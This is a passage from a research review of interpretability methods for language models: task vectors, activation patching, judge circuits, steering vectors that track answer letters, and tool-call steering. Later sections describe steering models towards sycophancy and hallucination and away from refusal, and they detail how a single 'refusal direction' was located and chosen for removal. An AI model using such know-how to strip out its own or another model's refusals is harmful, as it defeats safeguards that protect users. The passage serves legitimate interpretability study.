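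*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested a simpler vector, the average state after examples minus the average state without them, on 12 tasks and six models with seven to nine billion parameters. Accuracy on past tenses ranged from 82% to 98%. Accuracy at naming a word's category was 90% in base Gemma-2-9B and 8.5% in base Llama-3.1-8B. On the best tasks in the base Llama model, transferring a vector to a differently worded prompt lowered accuracy by less than 10 points. These scores use the best layer and strength for each vector, so they reflect performance after tuning rather than on a first attempt.

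Examples and instructions also appear to use some of the same internal mechanisms. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds task representations that are shared across prompting styles, at least when the model answers correctly. It suggests that some errors occur when these representations are too weak to overcome other associations. For example, a model asked who made the Bluesmobile may name the film the car appears in, *The Blues Brothers*, instead of Dodge.

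None of this explains how a model builds the vector from the examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the examples.

### Testing a condition and choosing a word

A single vector represents the task as one unit, but some rules have several steps. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) studied the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". The model has to test the condition and then turn the result into a word, a step the paper calls routing. Each prompt stated the rule, gave eight examples such as "Number: 6 Output: dog", and ended with a new number and "Output:". The examples fixed the answer form, but the model didn't have to infer the rule from them.

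A true condition normally goes with "dog", so a state that leads to "dog" could contain either the condition or the word. The researchers separated the two by swapping the rule in some prompts, so that numbers above 5 gave "cat". They copied last-token states from three source prompts into a base prompt with the normal rule and a number above 5, where the answer is "dog".

| Source prompt | Source's own answer | Patched answer if the state carries the condition | Patched answer if the state carries the word |
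|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rule, number not above 5 | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, number above 5 | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, number not above 5 | dog | cat | dog |

The last two rows distinguish the hypotheses. The researchers measured how often the patch flipped the answer and calculated the usual recovery score from the logit difference, with the base prompt as the corrupted run and the source prompt as the clean one. They counted a flip only if "dog" and "cat" together held at least 30% of the probability, to exclude patches that merely damaged the model. Under this rule, patching in a random vector of the same length flipped only about 2% of answers. The threshold is lenient, since up to 70% of the probability can be on other tokens.

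In Gemma-3-4B, with English prompts, the state switched abruptly from carrying the condition to carrying the word. In layers 20 to 22, patches from the swapped rule with a number above 5 never flipped the answer, while those with a lower number flipped it 97% to 100% of the time, so the state carried the condition. In layer 23, the rates were 99% and 0%, so the state carried the word.

The researchers repeated the experiment with the rule and examples in six languages but kept the answer words in English. The table gives the layer chosen for the condition and the first layer where the word took over, meaning a flip rate of at least 0.9 for the second source prompt in the table above.

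| Model | Number of layers | Layer for testing the condition | Layer where the word takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 21–22 | 23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 27–28 | 29–35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 23–27 | 30 |

The condition met the researchers' preset criteria in 17 of the 18 model-language combinations. The exception, Qwen in Tamil, narrowly missed one threshold at the chosen layer but passed at another layer.

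In Gemma-3-4B, patching the position of the number flipped the answer most often at layers 14 and 15 and had no effect by layer 20. The model seems to test the number where it appears and then move the result to the last token, much as the effect of the verb moved in Gong and colleagues' tool-calling prompts.

There is still some doubt about whether the state contains the truth value of the condition or just the number. Patching along a single learned direction for "true" recovered 67% of the logit difference, compared with 3% along a random direction, which suggests that the state contains the truth value. A stronger test would change the threshold between prompts. The number 4 satisfies "greater than 3" but not "greater than 5". Suppose its state were taken from a prompt with the first rule and patched into a prompt with the second rule and a low number. If the model then answered "dog",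 the state would have to contain the truth value. Thavarasa and Sukumar did not run this test, but they found that the same layers were involved for other conditions, such as whether a letter is a vowel.

### A router that works for one pair of words

Thavarasa and Sukumar then looked for a reusable part of the state that turns "true" or "false" into whichever word the rule assigns. They used a simplified form of distributed alignment search, the method Mueller and colleagues used to separate an option's position from its letter. In all three models, the part it found switched "dog" and "cat" correctly on each of 32 new prompts.

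With the labels "fox" and "owl", the same part switched at most 1.3% of answers. In Gemma-3-4B, it worked almost perfectly for "dog" and "cat" in Tamil and Chinese prompts, so it depended on the answer words, not the language of the rule. Training on two pairs of words at once didn't help with "fox" and "owl". Without the transfer test on "fox" and "owl", the perfect score on new prompts would have looked like strong evidence of a general router.

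Failing to find a general router is weaker evidence than locating the condition, because another method might find a router. Still, the failure suggests that an intervention on the condition is more likely than one on the answer to keep working when the answer words change. The order of the two steps also fits the multiple-choice results, where the right option's position became readable before its letter.

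### Copied labels

When a task has only a few labels, a model can do fairly well by repeating one it has just seen. Tony Zhao, Eric Wallace and colleagues showed in 2021 that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the examples or appeared near the end of the prompt. They exposed this bias by replacing the query with an empty one, such as "N/A", for which no label is right.

Antonym and translation prompts are less vulnerable to copying, because the right answer is usually a word that none of the examples contains. Copying is a concern with "dog" and "cat", so a researcher should use each label equally often and vary which one comes last. A matched pair of prompts also helps. The first source prompt in the "dog" and "cat" study changed one digit of the query and kept all the examples the same, so any pull towards a frequent or recent label was equal in both prompts and can't explain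 why patching flipped the answer.

Copying also has its own mechanism, induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a token and promote the token that followed it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds little overlap between induction heads and the heads that make up function vectors, though function-vector heads also score fairly high on the test for induction.

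### Examples that teach the format

Shuffling the outputs of the examples breaks the link between inputs and outputs but keeps the answer form. In Todd and colleagues' study, GPT-J still answered 39.1% of queries correctly with shuffled examples, and 5.5% with none. A high score after worked examples is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned the relation from them. But shuffled examples show more than the format, since a list of countries followed by the wrong capitals still makes it fairly obvious that the answer should be a capital.

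Arbitrary labels avoid this problem, because "dog" and "cat" have no connection to numbers above 5. The models in the "dog" and "cat" study scored at least 92.6% with these labels, so the models must have used the stated rule, the pairings in the examples, or both. Leaving out the rule would show whether the examples alone were enough.

*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) separates task from format more directly in Idefics2, a model that answers questions about images. It replaces the examples with two learned vectors, one for context and one for read-out. With the context vector alone, the share of prompts where the right answer was the most likely of the possible answers rose by 10 and 14 percentage points on two sets of questions. But the model produced the right answer on only 0.3% and 10.5% of prompts, because the most likely next token was usually not an answer. Most of the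 improvement appeared in the output only when the read-out vector was also present.

Function vectors can mix the task with the answer format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, took antonym vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice examples and added them to a prompt ending in "salty →" in Llama 3.1 70B. The open-ended vector raised the probability of " sweet" by 56 percentage points. The multiple-choice vector raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, so it carried over the format without the antonym.

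Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, argue that the examples are stored mainly as output templates. In a small Llama model, they replaced the states at all the example outputs with those from another task. This changed the task in 94% of cases when the source task was to capitalise a word and the original task was to repeat it. The swap never worked between capitalising a word and capitalising it with a full stop added. Some of these failures may instead occur because outputs with different numbers of tokens don't line up for patching. The single-position patches that failed were at the last example token and the first query token, not at the final separator, so they don't contradict the results of Hendel and colleagues or Todd and colleagues.

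### The order of the examples

Zhao and colleagues found that merely reordering one set of four examples in a sentiment task raised a small GPT-3 model's accuracy from near chance to 93%. A circuit or vector found with one order may therefore apply only to an order that happens to work. The usual control is to run the same examples in several orders, with each label in last place equally often, and to report the spread of results as well as the average.

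The vector studies give only indirect evidence on this point. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, using different examples and dummy queries, and vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks. This suggests that the vector doesn't depend heavily on the particular prompt, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts, which would hide any order that produced a poor vector. A more direct test would run the same examples in an order that works and in one that fails, then copy the final arrow's state from the successful run into the failed one.

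## Whether a finding survives a change of answer format

When a patch changes a model's answer from "No" to "Yes", the copied state may contain a judgment, such as that two sentences mean the same thing, or it may only promote the token "Yes". The logit difference can be the same in both cases. A state that contains the judgment could also affect an answer given as a number or a paragraph, while one that only promotes "Yes" should not. The antonym vector that Opiełka and colleagues took from multiple-choice examples failed a test of this kind because it promoted an open bracket instead of an antonym.

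### Ratings and yes/no answers

Researchers often use one language model to grade another's outputs, and the grade can depend on how they ask for it. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-3-12B compared two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model answered 3 when asked to rate their similarity from 1 to 5, but "No" when asked whether they were similar.

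The researchers looked for the source of such differences in five models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models judged whether a sentence was grammatical, whether one sentence followed from another, how similar two sentences were, how good a chatbot's reply was, and how positive a customer review was. Each task had a rating version and a version with labels such as "Yes" and "No". The clean and corrupted prompts had the same template and length but different content, for example a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. For ratings, the score to trace was the expected rating:

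$$E = \sum_{r=1}^{5} r\,p_r$$

Here $p_r$ is the probability of rating $r$ among the five rating tokens alone, so $E$ says nothing about answer-set mass.

Feldhus and colleagues used a form of attribution patching to rank the connections between components, including connections between positions. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in $E$ between the two prompts. They then compared the rating circuit with the yes/no circuit for the same task. They call the shared part the latent evaluator and the remaining parts task formatters. In their account, the latent evaluator computes a judgment in the middle and late layers, and separate task formatters near the output turn it into a number or a label.

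Logit lens results give some support for this order. Between about 50% and 85% of the way through the network, the shared components pointed to similar words in both formats, including "confirm" and "identical". At the last layer, the rating prompts gave number words, while prompts in the other format gave labels such as "true" and "false".

The attention heads fit the account less well. For the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, the three shared heads are in the last three of the model's 48 layers, while eight of the nine rating-only heads come earlier, in the first 27. Some of these rating-only heads carry information from the sentence to the question, which is worded differently in the two versions, so they may have more to do with reading the question than with producing the answer.

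### Removing the shared core

Components used for both ratings and yes/no answers may be used for almost any question, so Feldhus and colleagues tested whether the shared core was specific to judgment. They zeroed the outputs of the core's components and measured the models' factual knowledge. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads and feed-forward blocks, three times per model. The table shows percentage accuracy on MMLU's clinical-knowledge questions.

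| Model | Shared core | Intact model | Without shared core | Without random components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 blocks | 78 | 48 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 blocks | 76 | 47 | 22 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 blocks | 79 | 18 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 blocks | 88 | 85 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 blocks | 79 | 82 | 80 |

The paper concludes that the shared core is a separate module in every model except Gemma-3-12B, because removing it did no more damage than removing random components. This test is easy to pass. In the two smallest models, removing random components brought accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, so the core could pass even if removing it did a lot of damage. Removing it lowered accuracy by about 30 points. In Gemma-3-27B, neither removal had much effect. The result of random removal for Qwen2.5-14B has a standard deviation of 31 points over three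 draws, so a single draw that hit an essential block probably explains most of the drop.

The evidence that the core is necessary for judgment also comes from a different intervention than the one used for knowledge. To test judgment, the researchers replaced the core's connections one at a time with their values from the corrupted prompt until the ratings collapsed. The corrupted prompt's correct answer is the opposite one, so its values can push the rating the wrong way, which zeros do not. Using the same intervention for both would give a fairer comparison.

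Gemma-3-12B is a clear exception even by the paper's standard. Removing only its three shared heads lowered its score on MMLU's clinical knowledge questions from 79% to 63%, while removing three random heads had no effect. Feldhus and colleagues infer that this model's judgment is entangled with its knowledge. But removing the shared heads did not affect its performance on true/false questions, yes/no questions or simple factual recall. Since MMLU is a multiple-choice test, these heads may help the model choose or output an option, rather than storing the knowledge themselves.

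### Moving a judgment between formats

A more direct test is to copy states from one format into the other. Feldhus and colleagues saved the shared core's states from a prompt that the model rated highly, then copied them into a label prompt with different content that the model would normally answer negatively. They reasoned that the answer should become positive if the core carries the judgment, and that the copied states should have no effect if the judgment happens in the later branches. The table shows the percentage of answers that became positive.

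| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity | Reviews | Reply quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 99 | 100 | 66 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 4 | – | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15 | 4 | 50 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92 | 4 | 5 | 31 | 41 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 1 | 97 | 1 | 5 |

The results for Qwen2.5-7B are strong evidence of a judgment that both formats can use. States copied from prompts that ask for a number made the model answer "Yes", never "5". In the other four models, the copied states changed at least half of the answers in only 3 of 19 combinations. By the researchers' prediction, this counts against a shared judgment in most cases.

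Feldhus and colleagues suggest that the later branches can use the copied states only when few labels compete, but the results only partly fit this. Four models did fail on the entailment task, which has three labels, but Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on it, and Gemma-3-27B failed on grammar and reviews, which have only two labels each. The researchers acknowledge that where the transfer failed, the states may have been specific to ratings.

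They also tried steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal state to push its behaviour one way. A vector from grammar ratings raised Qwen2.5-7B's average rating on the entailment task from 2.75 to 4.94. But a vector from yes/no questions about similarity did not reliably raise similarity ratings, although the task was the same. The average rating changed by −0.78 in Qwen2.5-7B, −0.66 in Gemma-3-12B, −0.01 in Gemma-3-27B, +0.07 in Qwen2.5-14B and +0.43 in Llama-3.1-8B. They call these shifts negligible, which is fair for the two largest models, but in the other three the vector had an inconsistent effect.

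The vectors still worked when the subject changed, but not when the answer format did. The paper's explanation is that they carry an abstract judgment that the other format's output branch can't use. A simpler explanation is that a vector made from rating prompts partly encodes "answer with a high number". Such a vector would work on any rating task, but there would be no reason to expect a yes/no vector to work on rating tasks. All the successful steering tests used the 1-to-5 scale both to make the vector and to test it, so they can't distinguish these explanations.

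### Giving an old steering vector new letters

A stricter test keeps the multiple-choice format and changes only which letter stands for which meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, applied it to contrastive activation addition, a common way to make steering vectors. The method averages the difference between the states for examples with a target label, $h_i^+$, and those for examples with a source label, $h_i^-$. The researcher then adds the result to the model's state with strength $\alpha$:

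$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The main dataset was NormBank, which records whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. The prompts ended with "Answer:", and the researchers took the states from that position, about three quarters of the way through the network. When they made the vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, so a vector that points from taboo to expected also points from A to C.

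To separate the letters from the meanings, the researchers left each vector unchanged and gave the options new letters. Suppose A now means expected, B taboo and C normal. If the vector follows the meaning, it should raise A relative to B. If it follows the old letters, it should raise C relative to A. With illustrative changes in log probability of −1 for A, 0 for B and +2 for C, the two effects are:

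$$\text{meaning: } (-1) - 0 = -1, \qquad \text{old letters: } 2 - (-1) = 3$$

The vector has made "expected" less likely relative to "taboo". With the original letters, the same changes would have looked like a gain of 3 for "expected".

The next table gives the measured effects on the same log scale. They are averages over three pairs of labels and four models with seven to nine billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

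| Meanings of A, B and C | Effect on old letters | Effect on meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The vectors' effects matched the old letters more than the meanings in all five new arrangements. A researcher who tested only the original arrangement would have seen a gain of 4.63 but could not have told what caused it.

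The meanings still had some influence. If a vector only raised the old target letter and lowered the old source letter by equal amounts, its effect on meanings, averaged over the three pairs of labels, would be minus half its effect on letters in the second and third rows, and zero in the last three. The measured effect is above this baseline in every row except the last, where the two are almost the same. In the second row, for example, the baseline is about −1.5 and the measured effect is −0.33.

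Each letter always appeared on the same line in these prompts, so the vectors might have followed the line instead of the letter. To separate the two, Gao and colleagues combined the six arrangements with all six line orders and three sets of labels: A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3. The effect tied to the label was larger than the effect tied to the line in every model. The label effect shrank when the labels changed. In Mistral-7B, for example, it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with numbers. The vectors thus depend partly on a label's place in the usual sequence and partly on the familiar letters, much like the correct-letter heads in Chinchilla.

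### The part of the vector that moves the letters

Gao and colleagues next looked for the part of each vector responsible for this effect. For many prompts, they used gradients to find the direction in which a small change to the state would most increase one letter's logit relative to another's. Between 4 and 16 dimensions, depending on the model, were enough to capture over 90% of these gradients. The researchers then split each vector into a part inside this small space and a part outside it:

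$$v = v_{\text{in}} + v_{\text{out}}, \qquad \frac{\lVert v_{\text{in}}\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2} = 0.154, \qquad \frac{\lVert v_{\text{out}}\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2} = 0.846$$

The inside part is about 39% as long as the full vector ($\sqrt{0.154} \approx 0.39$), but it kept 96.3% of the effect on the old letters. The outside part kept 1.0%.

Some of this contrast follows from the method. The researchers chose the space for its influence on the letters, so a direction outside it should have little effect on them. But random vectors of the same length inside the space had only about 4% of the steering vectors' effect, so direction within the space must also matter. A vector built directly from the letter gradients, at the same length as the original, had almost twice the original's effect on the letters. The researchers could therefore reproduce the pattern without averaging any differences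 between taboo and expected behaviour.

The vector had little effect on meaning, with or without its letter part. Measured in option probabilities, the full vector had an effect of 0.215 on the old letters and 0.018 on the meanings. Without the letter part, its effect on the meanings was 0.006. The researchers also took vectors from the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the question or the options. These vectors had 98% less effect on the letters, but their effect on the meanings was also close to zero.

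In all four models, averaging the vectors made under all six arrangements of the letters produced a vector that depended less on the letters than the original did. In Llama and Gemma, the meaning became a stronger influence than the letters. With the original letters, the averaged vector had a gain of 1.26, compared with 4.62 for the original vector. When the models answered with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected", the averaged vector's gain was 3.91, compared with 2.85 for the original. Researchers who test only with the original letters would therefore prefer the original vector, even though it works less well when the models answer in words.

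### Cases where the vector follows the meaning

On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset that labels actions as bad, ok or good, the average result was the opposite. The effect on meanings was larger than the effect on the old letters in all five new arrangements. The effect on meanings ranged from 0.07 to 0.20 in option probability, while the effect on the old letters ranged from −0.02 to 0.10.

Layer depth, rather than the task, may explain why the Social Chemistry vectors followed the meaning more than the letters. In three of the four models, these vectors came from about halfway through the model instead of three quarters. When Gao and colleagues took NormBank vectors from the halfway point, they also followed the meaning slightly more than the letters. The letters became the stronger influence only in later layers. Taking the Social Chemistry vectors from a later layer would help separate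 the effects of task and depth.

The result also depends on the model. On MNLI, a set of entailment questions, the vectors followed the old letters in Llama, Mistral and Gemma but followed the meaning in Qwen2.5-7B. Feldhus and colleagues could also move a judgment from ratings to yes/no answers in Qwen2.5-7B. Together, these results suggest that the model represents some judgments in a form that doesn't depend much on the answer format. But its NormBank vectors followed the letters in later layers when the labels were A, B and C.

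### The first token and the written answer

If the answer letters are changed, the model must still answer with a letter, which people seldom ask for in conversation. Even when the model answers with a letter, the 2024 comparisons on MMLU showed that the first-token score can be well below the score for written answers in one model and nearly equal to it in another.

Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues proposed a prefill in 2025 that removes one cause of the gap. A low score without the prefill may therefore result from reading the answer at a badly chosen position rather than from the model's lack of knowledge.

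A prefill such as "The correct option is:" leaves the model little room to refuse, ask for clarification or object that none of the options is right. This makes the next token a better measure of which option the model prefers, but the token no longer shows whether the model would have chosen one without the prefill. This matters most for sensitive questions, where refusing may be the decision of interest. In that case, the original prompt is the one to study.

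### A steering effect that holds up in multiple choice

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, checked that the effects of steering on multiple-choice answers were real, then compared them with free-text results. The study used contrastive activation addition to steer seven behaviours in four models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each question had one option that showed the behaviour and one that did not. The score was the probability of the option that showed the behaviour, divided by the combined probability of both options.

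Strong steering can damage a model's other abilities, so Raj chose the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy too much on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. If $L_k(\alpha)$ is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$, the condition for a limit $\varepsilon$ is

$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

Raj used limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points, then fixed the settings and tested them on new questions. With the 1-point limit, only 9 of the 24 settings that used any steering kept both the behavioural effect and the required accuracy, compared with 40 of 55 with the 3-point limit and 43 of 56 with the 5-point limit.

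The loss of accuracy was the main reason for failure. The behavioural effect was stable, with an average gain of 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings and 0.124 on the new ones. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. However, the three benchmarks did not fully guard against lost accuracy. With the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Raj had not used to choose the settings, fell by an average of 10 points. Only 14 of the 56 individual drops were statistically reliable.

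### The same behaviours in free text

Raj then let the models write freely in response to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded each reply from 0 to 4 for how much of the behaviour it showed, without being told how the model that wrote it had been steered.

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing to please the user) | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
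| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination (making up facts) | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for the same three behaviours on two Llama 2 chat models. For multiple choice, they measured how much the gap between the two options' log probabilities changed. For free text, they used the median of three language models' grades on a scale from 0 to 10. The two columns have different scales and steering strengths, so only the direction and reliability of the effects can be compared.

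| Behaviour | Llama 2 model | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 |
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 |
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 |

In Raj's study, sycophancy has the clearest free-text effect, with grades rising in the expected order. Sycophancy also increased in free text in Gao and colleagues' study, reliably in the 7B model, but the multiple-choice score moved slightly the other way. A researcher who relied on that score would have rejected a vector that worked.

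The opposite error occurred with refusal. The vectors strongly affected the choice between two written options, but neither study found that they increased refusals in free text. Steering away from refusal did lower the average grade in Raj's study. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction that does change refusals, so the problem is probably with these vectors or prompts, not with steering refusal in general.

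Whether the hallucination effect survives the change of format depends on the model. In the 13B model, the effect was large in both formats, but in the 7B model the free-text effect was too small to distinguish from zero. In Raj's four models, steering in either direction raised the average grade slightly. This could happen if any strong change to a model's state makes its replies less accurate, which would also fit the drop on mathematics problems.

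The grades from Gao and colleagues deserve more trust because the team compared 180 of them with human scores and found a correlation of 0.93. Raj did no such check. That study also left out 12 of its 288 sets of replies because at least one reply in each exceeded the maximum length. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven when it was steered away from refusal and five when it was steered towards hallucination. Leaving them out was reasonable, but the averages omit some of the replies that steering disrupted most.

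A dependence on particular letters can't explain these mismatches. When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B in the published tests, the effects on refusal and hallucination stayed between 0.94 and 1.10 times their original size. A vector can therefore keep its effect when the letters are swapped and still fail in free text. Raj's hallucination vectors also worked in 7 of 8 cases on two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a separate test of common false beliefs. As with the steering vectors for ratings, changing the content mattered less than changing the format.

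### What a mismatch leaves open

Different answers in two formats can come from the same judgment. In the example of the boy and the lake, 3 is the middle of the scale, and the yes/no question does not define how similar two sentences must be to count as similar. If the model placed the pair at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, it could reasonably rate it 3 and also answer "No" if it treated only values above 0.6 as similar. The inconsistency would then come from the model's cutoff for "similar", and a single-token test of either answer could still have measured the judgment correctly.

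The final step can also lose information that an earlier state contains. Llama-3.1-8B's ratings of sentence similarity had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings. Feldhus and colleagues trained a single direction inside one component to predict the model's ratings, not the human ones, and its correlation with the human ratings was 0.82. Qwen2.5-7B showed no such gain, with correlations of 0.85 for the model's ratings and 0.84 for the internal direction.

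Free text is not a neutral standard either. An open question may lead the model to an answer other than the two offered in the multiple-choice version, and the grader scores the whole reply, including its tone and any later mistakes. The scores may also have no room to change. In Gao and colleagues' study, the refusal grades from GPT-5.1, one of three graders, changed by an average of exactly 0.00, with no spread in the confidence interval. This suggests that the grades were stuck at one end of the scale. If the unsteered models were already refusing completely, no vector could have increased their refusals.

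If patching in a copied state reliably changes the model's choice between A and B, that state affects the choice, even if a steering test fails when the model writes an essay. The failed test limits the claim to the A/B format. It doesn't show that the model has no general judgment, because the relevant information may be at another position or layer, or in a form the new prompt doesn't use.

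## Decisions that show in one token of a long output

All the formats so far require the researcher to rewrite the task. The researcher can instead leave the task alone and look for a token in the model's ordinary output that determines much of what follows. That token's logit can be traced even when the full reply runs to hundreds of tokens. But the token may determine less of the reply than it seems to, and the model may have made its choice before reaching it.

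### The marker that opens a tool call

Tool calls are the clearest case. Qwen3-8B opens each call with a special marker, which is the first token of its output when thinking mode is off.

An agent's prompt is harder to control because it contains role instructions, a description of each tool, a template for writing calls and the user's request, any of which could affect the choice. Gong and colleagues changed only the verb in their coding prompts, using five verbs that ask for action, such as "write" and "save", and five that ask for analysis, such as "discuss" and "review". They kept 500 pairs of prompts in which the action verb led to a tool call and the analysis verb led to text, and set aside 200 of these for testing.

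Patching had shown that by layer 24 of 36, the state at the last position was enough to restore the call in every test prompt. To reduce this state to one direction, the researchers took the difference between the two layer-24 states in each of the other 300 pairs and averaged the results:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left(h_i^{\text{action}} - h_i^{\text{analysis}}\right)$$

Adding $\mu$ at layer 24 raised the share of analysis prompts that led to a call from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from action prompts lowered their share from 100% to 0%. Adding $\mu$ also raised the marker's average logit from 25.1 to 32.5, close to its average of 32.3 on unaltered action prompts.

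In a separate control, the researchers fitted a new vector at each of four neighbouring layers. Layer 24 was the earliest at which both adding and subtracting the vector worked on every prompt. But at that layer a random vector of the same length also produced calls on 18.7% of the analysis prompts, compared with less than 1% at the other three, so the model may be unusually easy to push towards a call there.

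### A default and its suppression

Comparing a prompt that uses "write" with one that uses "discuss" shows that the verbs have different effects, but not which one changes the model's usual behaviour. Gong and colleagues therefore added requests with neutral verbs such as "handle" and "consider". The average probability of a tool call was 0.85 with these verbs and 0.004 with analysis verbs such as "discuss". The model therefore calls the tool by default in these prompts, and the analysis verbs suppress the call.

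Most of this default comes from the template for writing calls. Without the template, the probability of a call fell below one in a million even for neutral requests. With the template but no role instructions or tool descriptions, it was above 0.99 even for analysis requests.

The researchers also used transcoders, the auxiliary networks used to build attribution graphs, to look for the features that create the difference between the two prompts. Features more active on analysis prompts contributed nearly twice as much to this difference as features more active on action prompts. Switching off the five strongest suppressing features raised the call rate on unchanged analysis prompts to 25.5%, so these five account for less than half of the suppression.

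### From coding prompts to long conversations

A vector built from one-word contrasts in coding prompts might work only on such prompts, so Gong and colleagues also tested it on web searches, database queries and emails, and on requests without an action verb, such as questions that begin "Is it true that". The hardest test used multi-turn customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench, with contexts of 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and 16 to 43 tools. The researchers changed only the state at the next point where the model had to choose. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B's first token switched between a tool call and text.

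| Setting | Change | Choices tested | Switched by the vector (%) | Switched by a random vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, database and email | Add | 300 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Web, database and email | Subtract | 300 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Conversations, text turns | Add | 200 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| Conversations, tool calls | Subtract | 199 | 36.7 | 1.5 |
| No action verb, tool calls | Subtract at 1.5 times the strength | 160 | 100.0 | 16.2 |

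For the first two rows, the researchers rescaled the vector to suit each domain. In the conversations, they used it unchanged.

The random controls make it unlikely that the vector works in conversations merely by disturbing the model. Still, it left almost two thirds of the tool calls in place, so the choice there must depend on more than this one direction at its original strength. The logits are harder to interpret, because adding the vector in conversations raised the marker's logit by 19.4 on average, more than twice as much as in the coding prompts, but 30% of the turns still began with text. Other tokens' logits may also have risen, and measuring the difference between the marker's logit and theirs would have shown this.

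Results in the conversations were mixed for six other models, each with its own vector. Subtracting the vector suppressed between 61.3% and 97.0% of calls. Adding it converted 92.0% of text turns to calls in Mistral-Small-3.2-24B but only 7.5% in Qwen3.5-4B, even though the researchers had made that model's vector from telecom conversations in the same benchmark.

The perfect scores on coding prompts cover only pairs in which the verb changed the model's choice, because Gong and colleagues discarded the rest. They measured whether a tool call began, but not whether the model chose a suitable tool or gave it valid arguments.

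The format also shows the choice immediately, whereas with thinking turned on, the model would write its reasoning first and the marker might come hundreds of tokens later. Because every test uses the marker as its outcome, the vector could partly represent "write the marker" instead of "use a tool", much as Gao and colleagues' steering vectors followed the old answer letters. To tell these apart, one could ask the model to explain its choice in a sentence before making any call, then check whether the vector changes the explanation.

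### The first word of a refusal

Refusals have no special marker, but they tend to open with a few stock phrases. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this to estimate how likely a chat model is to refuse without generating a reply. For each model family, they listed the one or two tokens that usually begin a refusal. For Llama 3 and Gemma, this was just "I", as in "I cannot". For Qwen, it was "I" and "As", the latter from "As an AI". With $R$ for this set of tokens, they added up the tokens' probabilities and took the log-odds:

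$$P_R = \sum_{t\in R} p_t, \qquad \text{refusal score} = \log\frac{P_R}{1-P_R}$$

The score is the logit difference between the refusal openings and all other tokens, so a score of 0 means that the refusal openings have a total probability of 50%. Because the two groups cover every token, a separate check on answer-set mass is unnecessary. The drawback is that any opening missing from the list counts as compliance.

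The researchers needed a cheap score because they had many candidate directions to test. At each layer, and at each position of the chat template after the user's instruction, they subtracted the average state for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. They then tried each direction on 32 new instructions of each kind. They chose the one whose removal lowered the refusal score most on harmful instructions, provided that it met three conditions:

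- Adding the direction had to bring the average score on harmless instructions above 0.
- Removing it had to leave the next-token distribution on harmless instructions almost unchanged, with a KL divergence below 0.1.
- It had to come from the first 80% of the layers.

The last condition guards against directions from the final layers that could lower the score simply by blocking the word "I", since the model might then refuse in other words. Contrastive steering vectors run the same risk with answer letters, but here the researchers took precautions.

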